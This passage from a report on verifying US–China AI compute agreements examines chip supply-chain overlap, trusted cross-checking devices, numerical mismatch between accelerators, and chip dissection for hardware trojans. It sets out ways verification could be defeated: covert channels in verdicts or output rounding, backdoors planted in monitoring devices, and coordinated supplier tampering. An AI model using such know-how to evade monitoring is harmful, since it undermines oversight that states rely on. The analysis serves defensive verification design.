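An instruction set specifies what a processor's commands do. Two companies can build completely different circuits for the same instruction set, as Intel and AMD have done for decades, so sharing one is a much weaker connection than sharing a core design.

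Chinese and American processors can also share security flaws because they use the same technique of predicting what a program will do next and running those instructions early. Linux, the operating system on most servers, keeps lists of processors that need protection from known flaws. In 2025 its developers added one of Huawei's newer Arm server processors to the list for Spectre-BHB, a variant of Spectre that also affects Intel's and Arm's designs. Huawei had developed its own core, but that core used the same kind of prediction.

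**Hygon's** processors are by far the closest to an American design. In 2016 AMD formed joint ventures with a Chinese partner and licensed them its first Zen design. The resulting processor, Dhyana, appeared in 2018. The United States restricted dealings with Hygon in 2019, and AMD didn't license later generations to it. Hygon has since changed the design, but it started with AMD's circuits and instruction set.

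Hygon's memory protection comes from AMD too. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization gives each virtual machine its own encryption key, which a small security processor manages. Hygon's China Secure Virtualization works the same way, but with Chinese encryption algorithms in place of the foreign ones. Its Linux driver extends AMD's.

Researchers have confirmed that Hygon's cores share some of AMD's flaws. Linux lists Hygon's processors, along with related AMD processors, as vulnerable to Retbleed and Inception, two later relatives of Spectre. It is less clear whether Hygon shares AMD's known memory-encryption flaws, because nobody appears to have published a test for them on a Hygon machine. Switching to a Chinese cipher wouldn't be enough to remove the weakness behind the cheap hardware attacks of 2025, because any cipher used in the same way would also produce repeated patterns. A Verifier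 should assume that Hygon's memory protection has this weakness until someone shows otherwise.

Hygon also makes accelerators, and their software is compatible with ROCm, AMD's equivalent of CUDA. Hygon's accelerators would therefore be a worse choice than Huawei's for a Verifier that wanted a Chinese accelerator to compare with an AMD one.

**Zhaoxin** is a joint venture that VIA and the Shanghai city government founded in 2013. Its first products were close to VIA's own, but its later cores are more original. Neither company's chips are common in American data centres, so this ancestry matters less in practice than Hygon's.

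**Loongson** has moved furthest from foreign designs. It used the American MIPS instruction set for years before introducing its own, LoongArch, in 2021. Linux developers noticed that the first LoongArch code they received resembled MIPS code, but no major American server processor uses MIPS today. Loongson may therefore have less recent design history in common with American servers than any other family in the table, although both run Linux.

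The RISC-V instruction set came from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, and companies in both countries now build on it. Cores from China's T-Head and America's SiFive have many cache weaknesses in common, which shows that companies developing chips separately from a shared specification can still end up with the same flaws.

### China's security standards

China has its own cryptographic algorithms, partly because its government didn't want to depend on American ones. SM2 creates digital signatures and exchanges keys, SM3 condenses a message into a short fingerprint, and SM4 encrypts data. Their common American counterparts are ECDSA, SHA-256 and AES. Chinese rules require certified domestic cryptography in many government and critical systems.

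The two countries' algorithms differ, so a weakness in one country's cipher won't necessarily appear in the other's. SM4, for example, encrypts data in 32 rounds with a structure unlike that of AES. SM3 is closer to its counterpart, SHA-256. Both process a message in 512-bit blocks, with 64 steps per block, and produce a 256-bit result.

SM2 has the most in common with its counterpart. Both SM2 and ECDSA rely on elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer would break both. They also need similar calculations. Let d be the signer's private key, k a secret number that changes with every signature, e a number derived from the message and r the first half of the signature. The second half, s, is:

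ECDSA: s = k⁻¹ × (e + r × d)

SM2: s = (1 + d)⁻¹ × (k − r × d)

The signer does the arithmetic modulo a fixed large number, so the "−1" means a modular inverse, which takes some work to compute. EUCLEAK, the timing flaw in Infineon's library, came from this step.

A chip that used the same leaky routine for SM2 would be inverting 1 + d, where d is the private key. Because d stays the same, a careful designer can compute the inverse once in a safe place and store it, a defence that ECDSA doesn't allow. Whether a Chinese security chip shares a flaw with a European one can therefore depend on how its engineers wrote the inversion routine, not just on which algorithm it uses.

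China also has its own security chip standard, the trusted cryptography module, which dates from 2007. It does much the same job as a trusted platform module (TPM) but uses the Chinese algorithms. The later international TPM 2.0 specification supports SM2, SM3 and SM4, so one chip can serve both markets. A Chinese chip based on the TPM 2.0 reference code could have had the two memory flaws that Quarkslab found in that code, whichever algorithms its customers used.

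### Confidential Computing on Chinese chips

Confidential computing for the Ascend began as a research design. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) at Huawei's Zurich laboratory and ETH Zurich built a version for the original Ascend 910. A key fixed in the hardware serves as the root of trust, and the chip measures its software as it starts up. NVIDIA's design also requires a protected environment on the host processor, whereas ASCEND-CC requires trust only in the accelerator. This is an advantage, because an attack that forged an Intel attestation wouldn't automatically defeat ASCEND-CC.

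It is unclear how much of this has reached customers. Baker and colleagues include Huawei in their examples of accelerators with such protection, but *EnclaveX* (2026) doesn't, although its examples aren't a full list. ASCEND-CC ran on a chip from 2019, which doesn't show that Huawei sells the design in newer chips.

More information is available about Huawei's ordinary processors. *virtCCA* (2023) describes a way to run Arm's newest Confidential Computing design on existing chips that have only TrustZone, Arm's older security feature. Huawei now offers a version of it on Kunpeng servers, which lets Chinese machines use software written for Arm's design before they have the hardware for it. A mistake in Arm's specification could therefore affect both a Kunpeng server and an American one, while a mistake in the virtCCA software would affect only the Kunpeng server.

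### Why suppliers separate faster than designs

Both governments are pushing their countries' supply chains apart. American export controls cut China off from TSMC's factories, advanced lithography and then HBM. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain whether the H20, an accelerator for the Chinese market, contained a backdoor, which NVIDIA denied. Chinese officials later discouraged large companies from buying NVIDIA's chips and told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones.

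Chinese companies are also making progress. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that CXMT began mass production on its fifth-generation memory platform in September, and that Huawei brought forward its next accelerator, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. The Global Times, which published the article, is state-run and has an interest in presenting the controls as a failure. But Epoch AI, which is much more doubtful about China's prospects, expects Huawei to run out of stockpiled TSMC dies and foreign HBM in 2026. If so, new Ascends will have fewer foreign parts whether or not Huawei catches up.

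China's AI chips will probably keep using some foreign parts, mainly because Huawei could produce much less computing power without them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026 using memory from all its sources. With Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* predicted in November 2025 that a lack of advanced equipment would hold back Chinese HBM for as long as export controls lasted. Huawei therefore has a strong incentive to use smuggled memory when it can get it, and no reason to disclose which chips contain it.

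Sales restrictions can stop a shipment of wafers, but they do little to undo the shared origins of Chinese and American hardware and software. They can't remove AMD's design from a Hygon processor or withdraw an open-source compiler that engineers in both countries already use. They may even encourage imitation, since Chinese customers who can no longer buy NVIDIA's chips want a replacement that runs the same programs.

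China's chip factories also have foreign roots. SMIC paid TSMC $200 million and gave it shares in 2009 to settle a lawsuit over trade secrets, and CXMT built its first memory chips on technology from Qimonda, a bankrupt German company. This history is a weak reason to expect shared flaws, because both companies have changed their processes many times since. American data centres, in turn, use optical modules from Chinese firms such as Innolight, so the separation is incomplete on the American side too.

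Among accelerators available in quantity, a new Ascend 950PR with Chinese memory is probably the most separate from NVIDIA's. An Ascend 910C from a year earlier could share both its foundry and its memory supplier with American chips. The table shows how separate the two countries' hardware is at each layer, with the date of the latest evidence.

| Layer | Relation to American hardware | Basis | Date of evidence |
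|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator architecture | Separate, with some copied ideas | Huawei's DaVinci cores | October 2026 |
| Control processors in the Ascend | Same lineage | Arm instruction set | October 2026 |
| Foundry, Ascend 910C | Same supplier in at least some chips | TSMC dies in teardowns | October 2025 |
| Foundry, Ascend 950 | Separate | SMIC's N+3 process | 2026 |
| Memory, Ascend 910C | Same supplier | Samsung and SK Hynix | October 2025 |
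| Memory, Ascend 950 | Probably separate in most chips, but disputed | CXMT likely, some smuggled HBM, source unnamed | November 2026 |
| Packaging | Probably separate | Chinese packaging industry | 2026 |
| Manufacturing machines | Same supplier | ASML, Besi and others | 2026 |
| Design software | Unknown for Huawei, same supplier likely for some rivals | American restrictions, lifted for others in July 2025 | August 2026 |
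| Low-level AI software | Mostly separate | CANN, with an LLVM-based compiler | October 2026 |
| AI frameworks and libraries | Same lineage | PyTorch, Triton, vLLM and ported DeepSeek code | October 2026 |
| Kunpeng and Phytium processors | Same lineage, by instruction set | Arm, and Spectre-BHB in a Huawei core | 2025 |
| Hygon processors | Same lineage, by circuit design | AMD's Zen, with AMD flaws on Linux's list | 2023 |
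| Zhaoxin processors | Same lineage, but a rare one | VIA's x86 designs | 2013 |
| Loongson processors | Mostly separate | LoongArch replaced MIPS | 2021 |
| RISC-V processors | Same lineage, by instruction set | Overlapping cache weaknesses | 2025 |
| Cryptographic algorithms | Separate, except for the mathematics behind SM2 | SM2, SM3 and SM4 | 2010 |
| Security modules | Separate standard, but same lineage in chips that also follow TPM 2.0 | Possible use of the same reference code | 2023 |
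| Confidential Computing on the Ascend | Separate, but known mainly from research | ASCEND-CC | July 2024 |

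## Can American and Chinese devices check each other?

Huawei's newest Ascend chips may be separate enough from NVIDIA's to make a cross-check worthwhile, in which both run the same task and their outputs are compared. But neither government would accept a result from a chip the other controls, so the cross-check has to work even if each side assumes the other has rigged its device.

### Official distrust of foreign chips

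When China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA about the H20 chip in July 2025, it pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry location tracking, and that American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. A few days later, NVIDIA denied that its chips had backdoors, and its chief security officer added that backdoors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers. The regulator published no evidence of a backdoor.

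The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, proposed to require location checks in advanced chips for export. Many verification proposals would add similar features, so a function that reassures one government may look like a backdoor to the other. In 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying from Micron, the American memory maker, after a security review whose technical findings it did not publish.

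The US government has acted on its distrust of Chinese devices mostly by banning purchases. A 2018 law bars federal agencies from buying certain equipment from Huawei, Hikvision, Dahua and other Chinese companies. From December 2027, a 2022 law will also restrict agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC, another Chinese memory maker. SMIC makes the Ascend 950's processor dies, so an American agency that wanted an Ascend for an auditing computer might need an exemption. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also warned companies that using Ascends could break export controls. The warning concerned the American technology that Huawei had probably used to make the chips, not hidden functions in them.

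Both governments want to protect their own chip companies, so it is hard to tell how much either fears backdoors. Their motive hardly matters for an agreement, because officials who have told their own agencies to avoid a chip can't easily ask the public to believe its results.

### Small trusted devices and an untrusted accelerator

Cankaya's 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, turns this distrust into a design rule. Each side treats every digital device as untrusted, even after inspection, unless that side made and assembled it at home. Read strictly, the rule would stop the United States from trusting most of its own companies' accelerators, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The design avoids this problem by requiring each side to trust only a few small, simple devices of its own. Cankaya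 calls each of these a trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

The first stage collects evidence. Suppose a user sends a request to an AI model in a Chinese data centre. An American network tap copies the traffic that enters and leaves the servers and turns each group of data packets into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. The hashes leave along an optical fibre. A passive splitter, little more than strands of glass fused together, divides the light so that both countries receive the same hashes. China recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the American tap sent nothing else. It keeps that copy, along with a list of what each part of it was.

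The second stage takes place later, in a sealed room inside the Chinese data centre:

1. The United States picks some hashes at random and sends its request into the room over a one-way link.
2. China supplies the data behind those hashes and the details needed to repeat the computing.
3. Splitters give the same data to every device in the room, and each device checks that the data match the hashes.
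4. Each side's device arranges for the computing to run again and compares the new result with the declared one.
5. Each device then examines the work for breaches of the agreement.
6. The devices compare their verdicts, and a short result leaves the room only if they match.

Even a correct verdict could carry a hidden message in the timing or colour of the light. Chinese equipment removes such messages by converting the outgoing signal from light to electricity and back. Another splitter returns a copy to the American device, which checks that China hasn't altered the verdict on the way out.

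Both sides have to trust the splitters, the one-way links and the walls of the room. These parts contain no digital logic, so inspectors can examine them under a microscope or take them to a laboratory, which is much easier than proving that a processor has no backdoors.

A small trusted device would be far too slow to run a large AI model, so step 4 needs a second machine. The trusted device, which Cankaya calls the instructor, passes the work to an ordinary accelerator, the executor, that nobody has to trust. The instructor sends the declared inputs but withholds the declared result, because the executor could otherwise return that result without doing the calculation. The instructor then compares the executor's result with the one China declared. In principle, the United States could use a Huawei Ascend to check work that China ran on other Ascends.

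The method assumes that the inputs contain no hint of the answer. But China supplies those inputs and might be able to hide the expected result in them in a form that only a rigged Ascend could read. Repeating some of the work on another company's accelerator would make this harder. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a Verifier could run computations on devices from different suppliers to detect backdoors whose activation has not been coordinated.

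Cankaya recommends at least three sets of equipment in the room, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. The sets should have different hardware, software and supply chains. Cankaya writes that the security of the cross-check "hinges on the different devices not having the same vulnerabilities", so they need independently sourced components and can't share too much code or architecture.

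Nobody has yet tested how well this works with truly different hardware. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, an earlier design meant to spread a program across physically diverse processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip. The new architecture is also a draft and leaves open basic questions, such as how to power the sealed room securely.

This approach suits running finished models better than the three-month training run in the earlier example, because a training cluster exchanges huge amounts of data internally. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or copy data from its much faster internal links.

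### What the comparison reveals

Suppose that an American device and a Chinese one examine the same segment of the Chinese run.

The simplest problem is a fault in one device. If a design mistake makes the American device report a violation in an honest segment, the Chinese device will disagree and no verdict will leave the room. When engineers repeat the check, an error caused by a stray particle will probably disappear, but a design mistake will recur. With only two devices, they still have to work out which one is wrong. A third device would give them a majority, which is evidence of which device is wrong but not proof.

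A fault that makes the American device miss a Chinese violation is much harder to find. The Chinese device would expose the fault only by reporting the violation, which China has a strong incentive to prevent. Comparing the two devices therefore tends to reveal only the faults that would harm China.

The comparison works best against a backdoor that one state plants in its own device. If the American device adds part of the Chinese model's weights to its verdict, the Chinese device's verdict won't include them, and the mismatch stops the leak. If the Chinese device falsely clears a bad segment, the American device's verdict will differ. China can block a verdict this way but can't forge one, and a country that wants to cheat unnoticed has to avoid causing many unexplained mismatches.

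Comparing the devices' verdicts would not stop every backdoor. A device could disagree on purpose, and each such fault would give the Verifier up to one bit of information, so the two sides need to agree on a maximum number of faults. A device could also give correct verdicts while sending secrets out by radio or along a power cable. The comparison would not detect this, so shielding and guards would have to prevent it.

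The most dangerous backdoor for the United States would be one that China had planted in the American device, perhaps through a Chinese memory chip on its circuit board, because both devices would then clear the segment.

A flaw common to both devices can also make them give the same wrong answer, which looks like confirmation. But they may still disagree, because a shared flaw doesn't always affect both devices in the same way, as the trusted platform modules showed.

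A flaw shared by both devices helps China to cheat. China can control its own device without the flaw, but its engineers can find it at home and practise using it before they try it on the American device. The flaw could also help American spies, who already control the American device and would need only a way to make the Chinese one approve a verdict with secrets in it.

A **compromised supplier that serves both sides** is worse because it can coordinate. A company that made design software or memory for both devices could give them the same hidden function and trigger. Their outputs would then match, so comparing them would not expose the tampering. Baker and colleagues' suggestion therefore works only against uncoordinated backdoors. The supplier needn't be working for either government, since a third country or a criminal group could use it to deceive both.

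### Does a Chinese device give the United States redundancy?

China's device will report that the segment is compliant whether or not China has kept the agreement, which is a serious objection to treating the two devices as a redundant pair. Because the report is about equally likely in either case, it gives the United States almost no evidence about whether China has complied.

Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that a segment contains a violation, and that its device misses one violation in a hundred and never raises a false alarm. After the American device clears the segment, the chance falls to about 0.11%, and it stays there after the Chinese device clears the segment too. If a second American device had cleared it instead, with β = 0.1 between the two, the chance would have fallen to about 0.012%.

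The table extends this calculation to other combinations. It assumes that any disagreement leads to an investigation, that a neutral state's device also misses one violation in a hundred, and that this device shares no weakness with the American ones.

| Devices in the room | Probability that a violation goes unnoticed |
|---|---|
| One American | 0.01 |
| One American, one Chinese | 0.01 |
| Two American, one Chinese | 0.00108 |
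| One American, one Chinese, one neutral | 0.0001 |
| Two American, one Chinese, one neutral | 0.00001 |

The calculation leaves out any weakness that China already knows about, which could raise all of these figures considerably.

Cankaya's own account of what a cheating Prover must overcome is consistent with the objection, since it lists the Verifier's monitoring hardware and, optionally, a third party's, but not the Prover's. The same reasoning applies to the American and Chinese power meters described at the beginning, so an American inspector learns little from a Chinese meter that shows nothing wrong.

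The Chinese device does help the United States in less direct ways, mainly by helping it gain access. China would never let an American device read its model weights without some means of controlling what that device sends out, so without the Chinese device, China might not allow the American one at all.

The Chinese device can also protect the United States from making a false accusation, but only if China offers more than a denial, since it would deny a true accusation as readily as a false one. China could publish hashes of its intermediate results. The two sides could then search for the first step at which their calculations differ and repeat only that step on a third machine. This is far easier than settling a dispute about months of computing. Computer scientists call this approach refereed delegation.

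A false verdict from the Chinese device stays on record, so if better methods appear later, the United States can use the stored hashes to retest the old claims.

The United States would therefore need at least two suppliers that it trusts, whatever China installs. Cankaya does want several minimal devices from different supply chains for the network taps. The instructors need this diversity more than the executors do, because a faulty executor will usually produce a mismatch, while a faulty instructor can accept a false result. Instructors and taps can use fairly simple chips, which more foundries can make. For example, TSMC makes AMD's FPGAs, while Intel makes Altera's recent Agilex FPGAs.

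China has fewer options when it checks an American data centre. It could pair a Loongson processor with a Huawei Kunpeng. The two have different designers and instruction sets, but SMIC may well make both. A Hygon processor would be a poor choice because its design originated at AMD, and American engineers may know its weaknesses better than Chinese engineers do.

A neutral state has more to gain from using both American and Chinese devices. Suppose Brazil has joined the agreement but has no verification hardware of its own. If both devices find no violation at a Chinese data centre, Brazil can believe the result without trusting either government's honesty, because the United States has no reason to cover for China. With only an American device there, Brazil could still believe a finding of no violation, but not a reported violation. The Chinese device would give Brazil the same kind of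 assurance about a data centre in the United States. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that a third country without strong intelligence agencies might trust the United States to catch Chinese violations and China to catch American ones.

Brazil would still learn little from a disagreement, since either country might be at fault. It would also have no protection if the two governments broke the agreement together, or if a shared flaw misled them both.

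A neutral state could help the United States in return by supplying its own device, as the table shows. Europe might be able to provide a small one, because Infineon and other leading makers of secure elements are based there. A neutral executor is much less likely, because a third country would almost certainly have to buy a powerful accelerator from an American or Chinese company, and its device would then share a supplier with the American or the Chinese one. Baker and colleagues expect that Provers would find a third-party Verifier easier to trust, but that it would take longer to set up and lack the major powers' intelligence. One compromise they suggest is a national verification office that hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

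### Why honest accelerators disagree

A cross-check also depends on honest devices getting the same result, and different accelerators usually don't. Computers round the numbers in most AI calculations, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number disappears in rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

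An accelerator adds millions of numbers in parallel, and each design groups them differently. In an example from *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), the same calculation gave 0.99999994 on an NVIDIA A100 and 0.99999905 on the newer H100. Such differences accumulate as data pass through a model. In tests for *EigenAI* (2026), outputs from H100s in two machines matched every time, while outputs from an A100 and an H100 never matched exactly.

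Chips from rival companies produce different results for the same reason. In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models*, Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on an NVIDIA A100 and an AMD MI210. For one model with 8 billion parameters, only 9.3% of the logits, the scores a model uses to pick its next word, were identical to the last bit. They traced one source of the mismatch to the matrix instructions built into each chip, which ordinary software settings can't change.

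Calculating with more precise, 32-bit numbers didn't solve the problem. It cut the average squared error in the logits by 43%, but still only 11.2% of the logits were identical, and the calculations took about three times as long.

The finished text is more likely to match, at least for short answers. Fuadi and colleagues found that 93.5% of the 8-billion-parameter model's answers, which averaged about 12 words or word fragments, were the same on both chips. One different word changes what the model writes after it, so longer answers match less often. Only about a third of another model's 1,024-fragment responses were the same on both chips.

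Rounding differences also affect training. Fuadi and colleagues trained a small model twice on a larger model's outputs, running the larger model on NVIDIA hardware the first time and AMD hardware the second. The two small models answered 431 questions differently on a standard knowledge test. An American Verifier who repeated a long stretch of Chinese training on another company's chips should therefore expect a somewhat different model, even if China had been honest.

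No comparable measurement between NVIDIA and Huawei seems to be public, but differences in their hardware and software give reason to expect a mismatch at least as large. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) explains that the older Ascend 910A has no matrix units for 32-bit numbers, so software has to approximate 32-bit calculations with 16-bit units. According to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), the Ascend version of vLLM is a separate codebase that replaces large parts of the original.

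The Verifier then has to decide how much difference to accept. A strict limit produces false alarms. If one in a thousand honest calculations exceeds the limit, a Verifier making 10,000 checks a day will get about ten false alarms. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the Verifier treated every technical error as a deliberate violation. But if both sides get used to dismissing mismatches as technical errors, a side that cheats can use the same excuse.

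A loose limit could let the Prover conceal messages in small variations of the output, run modified software, or process undeclared work in the same batch as declared work (Cankaya, 2026, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*). Statistical tests can limit how much information escapes this way but can't reduce it to zero.

### Repeating a calculation exactly

The best solution is to remove the differences, so that any mismatch must have another cause. Recent research offers several ways to do this, each with a different drawback for the cross-check.

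**Reproducing the rounding** requires no change to the Prover's software. Cankaya's tests found that NVIDIA chips running common AI software give identical results each time, as long as the conditions stay the same. The exceptions came from a few routines in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they happen to finish. Otherwise the Prover needs to record only:

- the model of chip
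- the exact model weights
- how it divided the work among chips
- the versions of its software
- the batch size, meaning how many requests the chip processed together

With this information, Cankaya used an ordinary processor to predict the results of four NVIDIA chips, including the A100 and H100. In one test on part of a language model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched to the last bit. *Hawkeye* (2026) also reproduces NVIDIA's matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

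An American processor and a Chinese one could each predict what an NVIDIA chip should have produced without using an NVIDIA chip, which is a considerable advance for two countries that distrust each other's accelerators. The method is slow, but checking only a random sample of results keeps the workload manageable. Rounding can also provide evidence of undeclared work, because including such work in a batch can change the last digits of the declared results.

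Cankaya's emulator covers only NVIDIA chips running finished models. Training uses more routines whose order of operations varies, though AI developers have alternatives to them. Other researchers have mapped how some AMD chips round, so an AMD version looks feasible.

The emulator could also create a new common weakness, because a mistake in it would affect both verdicts if both countries copied the same program. They could write separate versions, but both would need the same description of how the chip rounds numbers, much as Knight and Leveson's students all worked from one specification. The risk is smaller here because engineers can test each emulator against a real chip, and most mistakes would show up as mismatches.

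**Fixing the order of addition** changes the Prover's software instead. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents routines that always add numbers in the same order and avoid NVIDIA's specialised matrix units. The routines produced identical results on three generations of NVIDIA chip in all seven tests. An earlier method that relied on greater precision didn't produce identical results on all three chips in any test. The new routines ran 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than that method, but they cover only a model's linear layers, which account for most of the arithmetic.

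The same approach might work between rival companies. When Fuadi and colleagues made the NVIDIA and AMD chips add numbers one at a time in the same order, all 15,552 results matched, whereas more than nine in ten differed with the usual matrix instructions. Adding one at a time would be far too slow for a large model, so a practical check depends on whether routines like those of Cooper and colleagues would also give identical results on AMD and Huawei hardware.

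Fixed-order routines have a disadvantage for verification. Within certain limits, Cooper and colleagues' routines give the same answer to a request no matter how many others the chip processes with it, so the last digits no longer show whether the Prover added undeclared requests to a batch. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could instead require routines whose results depend on whatever the Verifier wants to check. The parties may therefore have to choose between results that are easy to compare across different chips and results that show more about what the Prover did.

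**Whole-number arithmetic** avoids rounding when numbers are added. Baker and colleagues call it the simplest solution for running finished models. The order of addition no longer matters, provided that both chips handle overflow suitably. If a chip caps results at 127, then 127 + 50 − 50 comes to 77, but adding 50 − 50 first gives 127. The Prover would have to convert its model to whole numbers, which many companies already do to save computing power.

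Even with exact replay, hardware errors would occasionally cause a mismatch. Baker and colleagues cite one study that found at most about one memory error per billion hours of a device's operation, and another that found at most about thirty. These errors are rare enough for the Verifier to repeat any check that fails.

An American Verifier checking a Chinese cluster of Huawei Ascend chips lacks a detailed account of how those chips round. Shih and colleagues discuss research on verification that both countries could trust, and measuring the Ascend's arithmetic might be a fairly uncontroversial first project because it needs no secret models or data. Until someone does this, a Verifier who wants an exact check without changing China's software will probably have to run it on Huawei's chips.

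## Can simple or open chips make up for a lack of suppliers?

A Verifier that can't find two independent suppliers could rely on a single device if both sides have examined it thoroughly enough to trust it. They would have to confirm that the finished chip matches its design and that the design contains no backdoor. Engineers can do this reasonably well for small, old-fashioned chips, but not yet for accelerators.

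### Comparing a chip with its design

A chip is a stack of thin layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above them. Chip companies already take finished chips apart to find out why one failed or to gather evidence for a lawsuit. In the method Baker and colleagues describe, technicians remove one layer at a time and scan each with an electron microscope. The Verifier would then compare the images with the layout (the detailed drawing the foundry received) and check that the layout matches the circuit the designer declared.

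This process destroys the chip, because technicians have to grind or etch away each layer to see the next. The Verifier can therefore inspect only other chips from the same production run, not the ones it will use.

The Verifier would also have to check that the layout matches the declared circuit. It could work out the circuit from the images, or rerun the design software to see whether it produces the same layout. Baker and colleagues warn that the software may not give the same result twice, and that running it on a single modern design can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

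In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) used four real chips from successive manufacturing generations to test how reliably microscope images reveal changes to a layout. The red team, which played the attacker, couldn't alter finished chips, so it altered the design files instead, according to All About Circuits. Each chip then differed from its file in ten places, as if someone had added or replaced ten of its standard cells.

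The other group, the blue team, didn't know where the changes were. It milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, then imaged it. Its software looked for working cells where the design showed only filler, and compared each remaining cell with a reference image of that cell type.

| Process node | Cells | Area imaged | Imaging time | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
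| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, including every added cell. It missed three of the six replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The false alarms, some of which came from dust or debris, matter less because an analyst can recheck 360 places. According to Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, working in a clean room would improve detection, and machine learning could probably catch the changes the team missed.

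A useful backdoor would probably need several replaced cells. If it needed four, and each had an even chance of escaping notice, all four would escape about 6% of the time. This assumes each cell is missed independently, but one blurred image could hide several neighbouring cells. The estimate is also based on only six replaced cells.

The blue team imaged only the layer that contains the cells, so a change confined to the wiring above would take more work to find. Because Puschner and colleagues also assumed that the original layout had no backdoors, their method can expose a foundry that alters the design but not a designer who builds in a backdoor.

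The method would be far slower on an accelerator such as NVIDIA's H100, which covers about 800 square millimetres. At the pace of the 28-nanometre scan, one microscope would need nearly three and a half years to image a single layer, and forty microscopes would need a month. The H100's transistors are also much smaller, so the images would have to be sharper.

### Changes that leave the shapes alone

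Some changes are harder to see than a swapped cell. Manufacturers control how silicon conducts electricity by adding small amounts of other elements, a process called doping. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues proposed that an attacker could change how a circuit behaves by altering only the doping. The wiring would stay the same, and they assumed that an inspector with a microscope wouldn't notice the change.

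Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, built a test chip and found that a scanning electron microscope could distinguish all four relevant combinations of doping. Inspectors can therefore detect altered doping, at least on this kind of chip. But inspection is slower because they have to image a layer close to the transistors, which can take up to 16 times as many pictures as a layer of metal wiring.

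Nobody knows where a government would hide a malicious circuit. Becker and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had reported finding one in a real product, so researchers have had to invent the attacks as well as the defences.

A designer might try to make inspection unnecessary by leaving no room in the layout for an attacker to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest on a 7-nanometre process in which 23 chip designers, in four teams, defended their layouts against three attackers. Even the highly optimised layouts had some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit.

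### Can a Verifier check an accelerator after manufacture?

Harack and colleagues argue that states can't verify the most advanced chips after manufacture and would have to build them cooperatively. They know of no way to image all of an accelerator, which has tens of billions of transistors under dozens of layers, without destroying it. They also know of no way to prove that two chips are identical, so finding dozens of dissected chips clean doesn't guarantee that the next one is.

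X-ray imaging may eventually weaken this argument. Researchers at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute have used it to map the wiring of modern chips in detail down to a few nanometres. But they needed a particle accelerator the size of a sports stadium, and they mapped only a tiny fraction of each chip.

A random sample is more likely to expose a cheater who needs many altered chips than one who needs only a few. Suppose the Chinese cluster has 4,000 accelerators and inspectors choose 300 to dissect. If 40 accelerators contain a backdoor, the inspectors have about a 96% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one does, the chance is 7.5%.

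Hiding a large training run would probably take many altered chips, so the United States could learn a lot by checking a sample. But Harack and colleagues point out that one altered chip inside a protected group might be enough to steal the group's shared data. Sampling is therefore better at ruling out false records than at reassuring China that its model weights are safe.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about dissection, although they class it as technically ambitious. They suggest speeding it up by grinding several copies of the chip down to different layers and scanning them all at once. Microscopes could also use many electron beams, since some machines that make masks for chip factories already have 260,000. Scanning only the parts that verification depends on, such as the security module, would save the most time. If that module covered one square millimetre, each layer would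 take about a day and a half at the pace of the 28-nanometre scan, though an accelerator's finer features would take longer.

The memory that holds the first program a chip runs at start-up also needs inspection, because malicious firmware can hide itself when it reports on its own condition. Baker and colleagues note that manufacturers often burn this program permanently into the chip. A mistake in it may be impossible to repair, as Apple has found.

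The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because they apply different standards of proof. Harack and colleagues want proof about every part of every chip, which dissection can't provide, while Baker and colleagues would accept strong evidence about selected parts of a sample. Both groups also regard supervised manufacture as a solution, since inspectors from both countries would follow a chip from its design through the foundry and have much less to reconstruct afterwards.

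Secrecy is the main obstacle to supervised manufacture. TSMC and NVIDIA owe part of their lead to trade secrets, and Harack and colleagues expect firms and their governments to resist any scheme that might reveal them. Baker and colleagues think disclosure might do less harm than it seems, partly because thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading AI chip technology, but a company that still leads its market may not be persuaded.

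The two sides would also have to cooperate on the keys used to sign firmware. Otherwise, a designer that one side distrusts could sign an update that replaces the trustworthy firmware after the inspectors leave. Baker and colleagues propose generating the keys securely and revoking the designer's keys.

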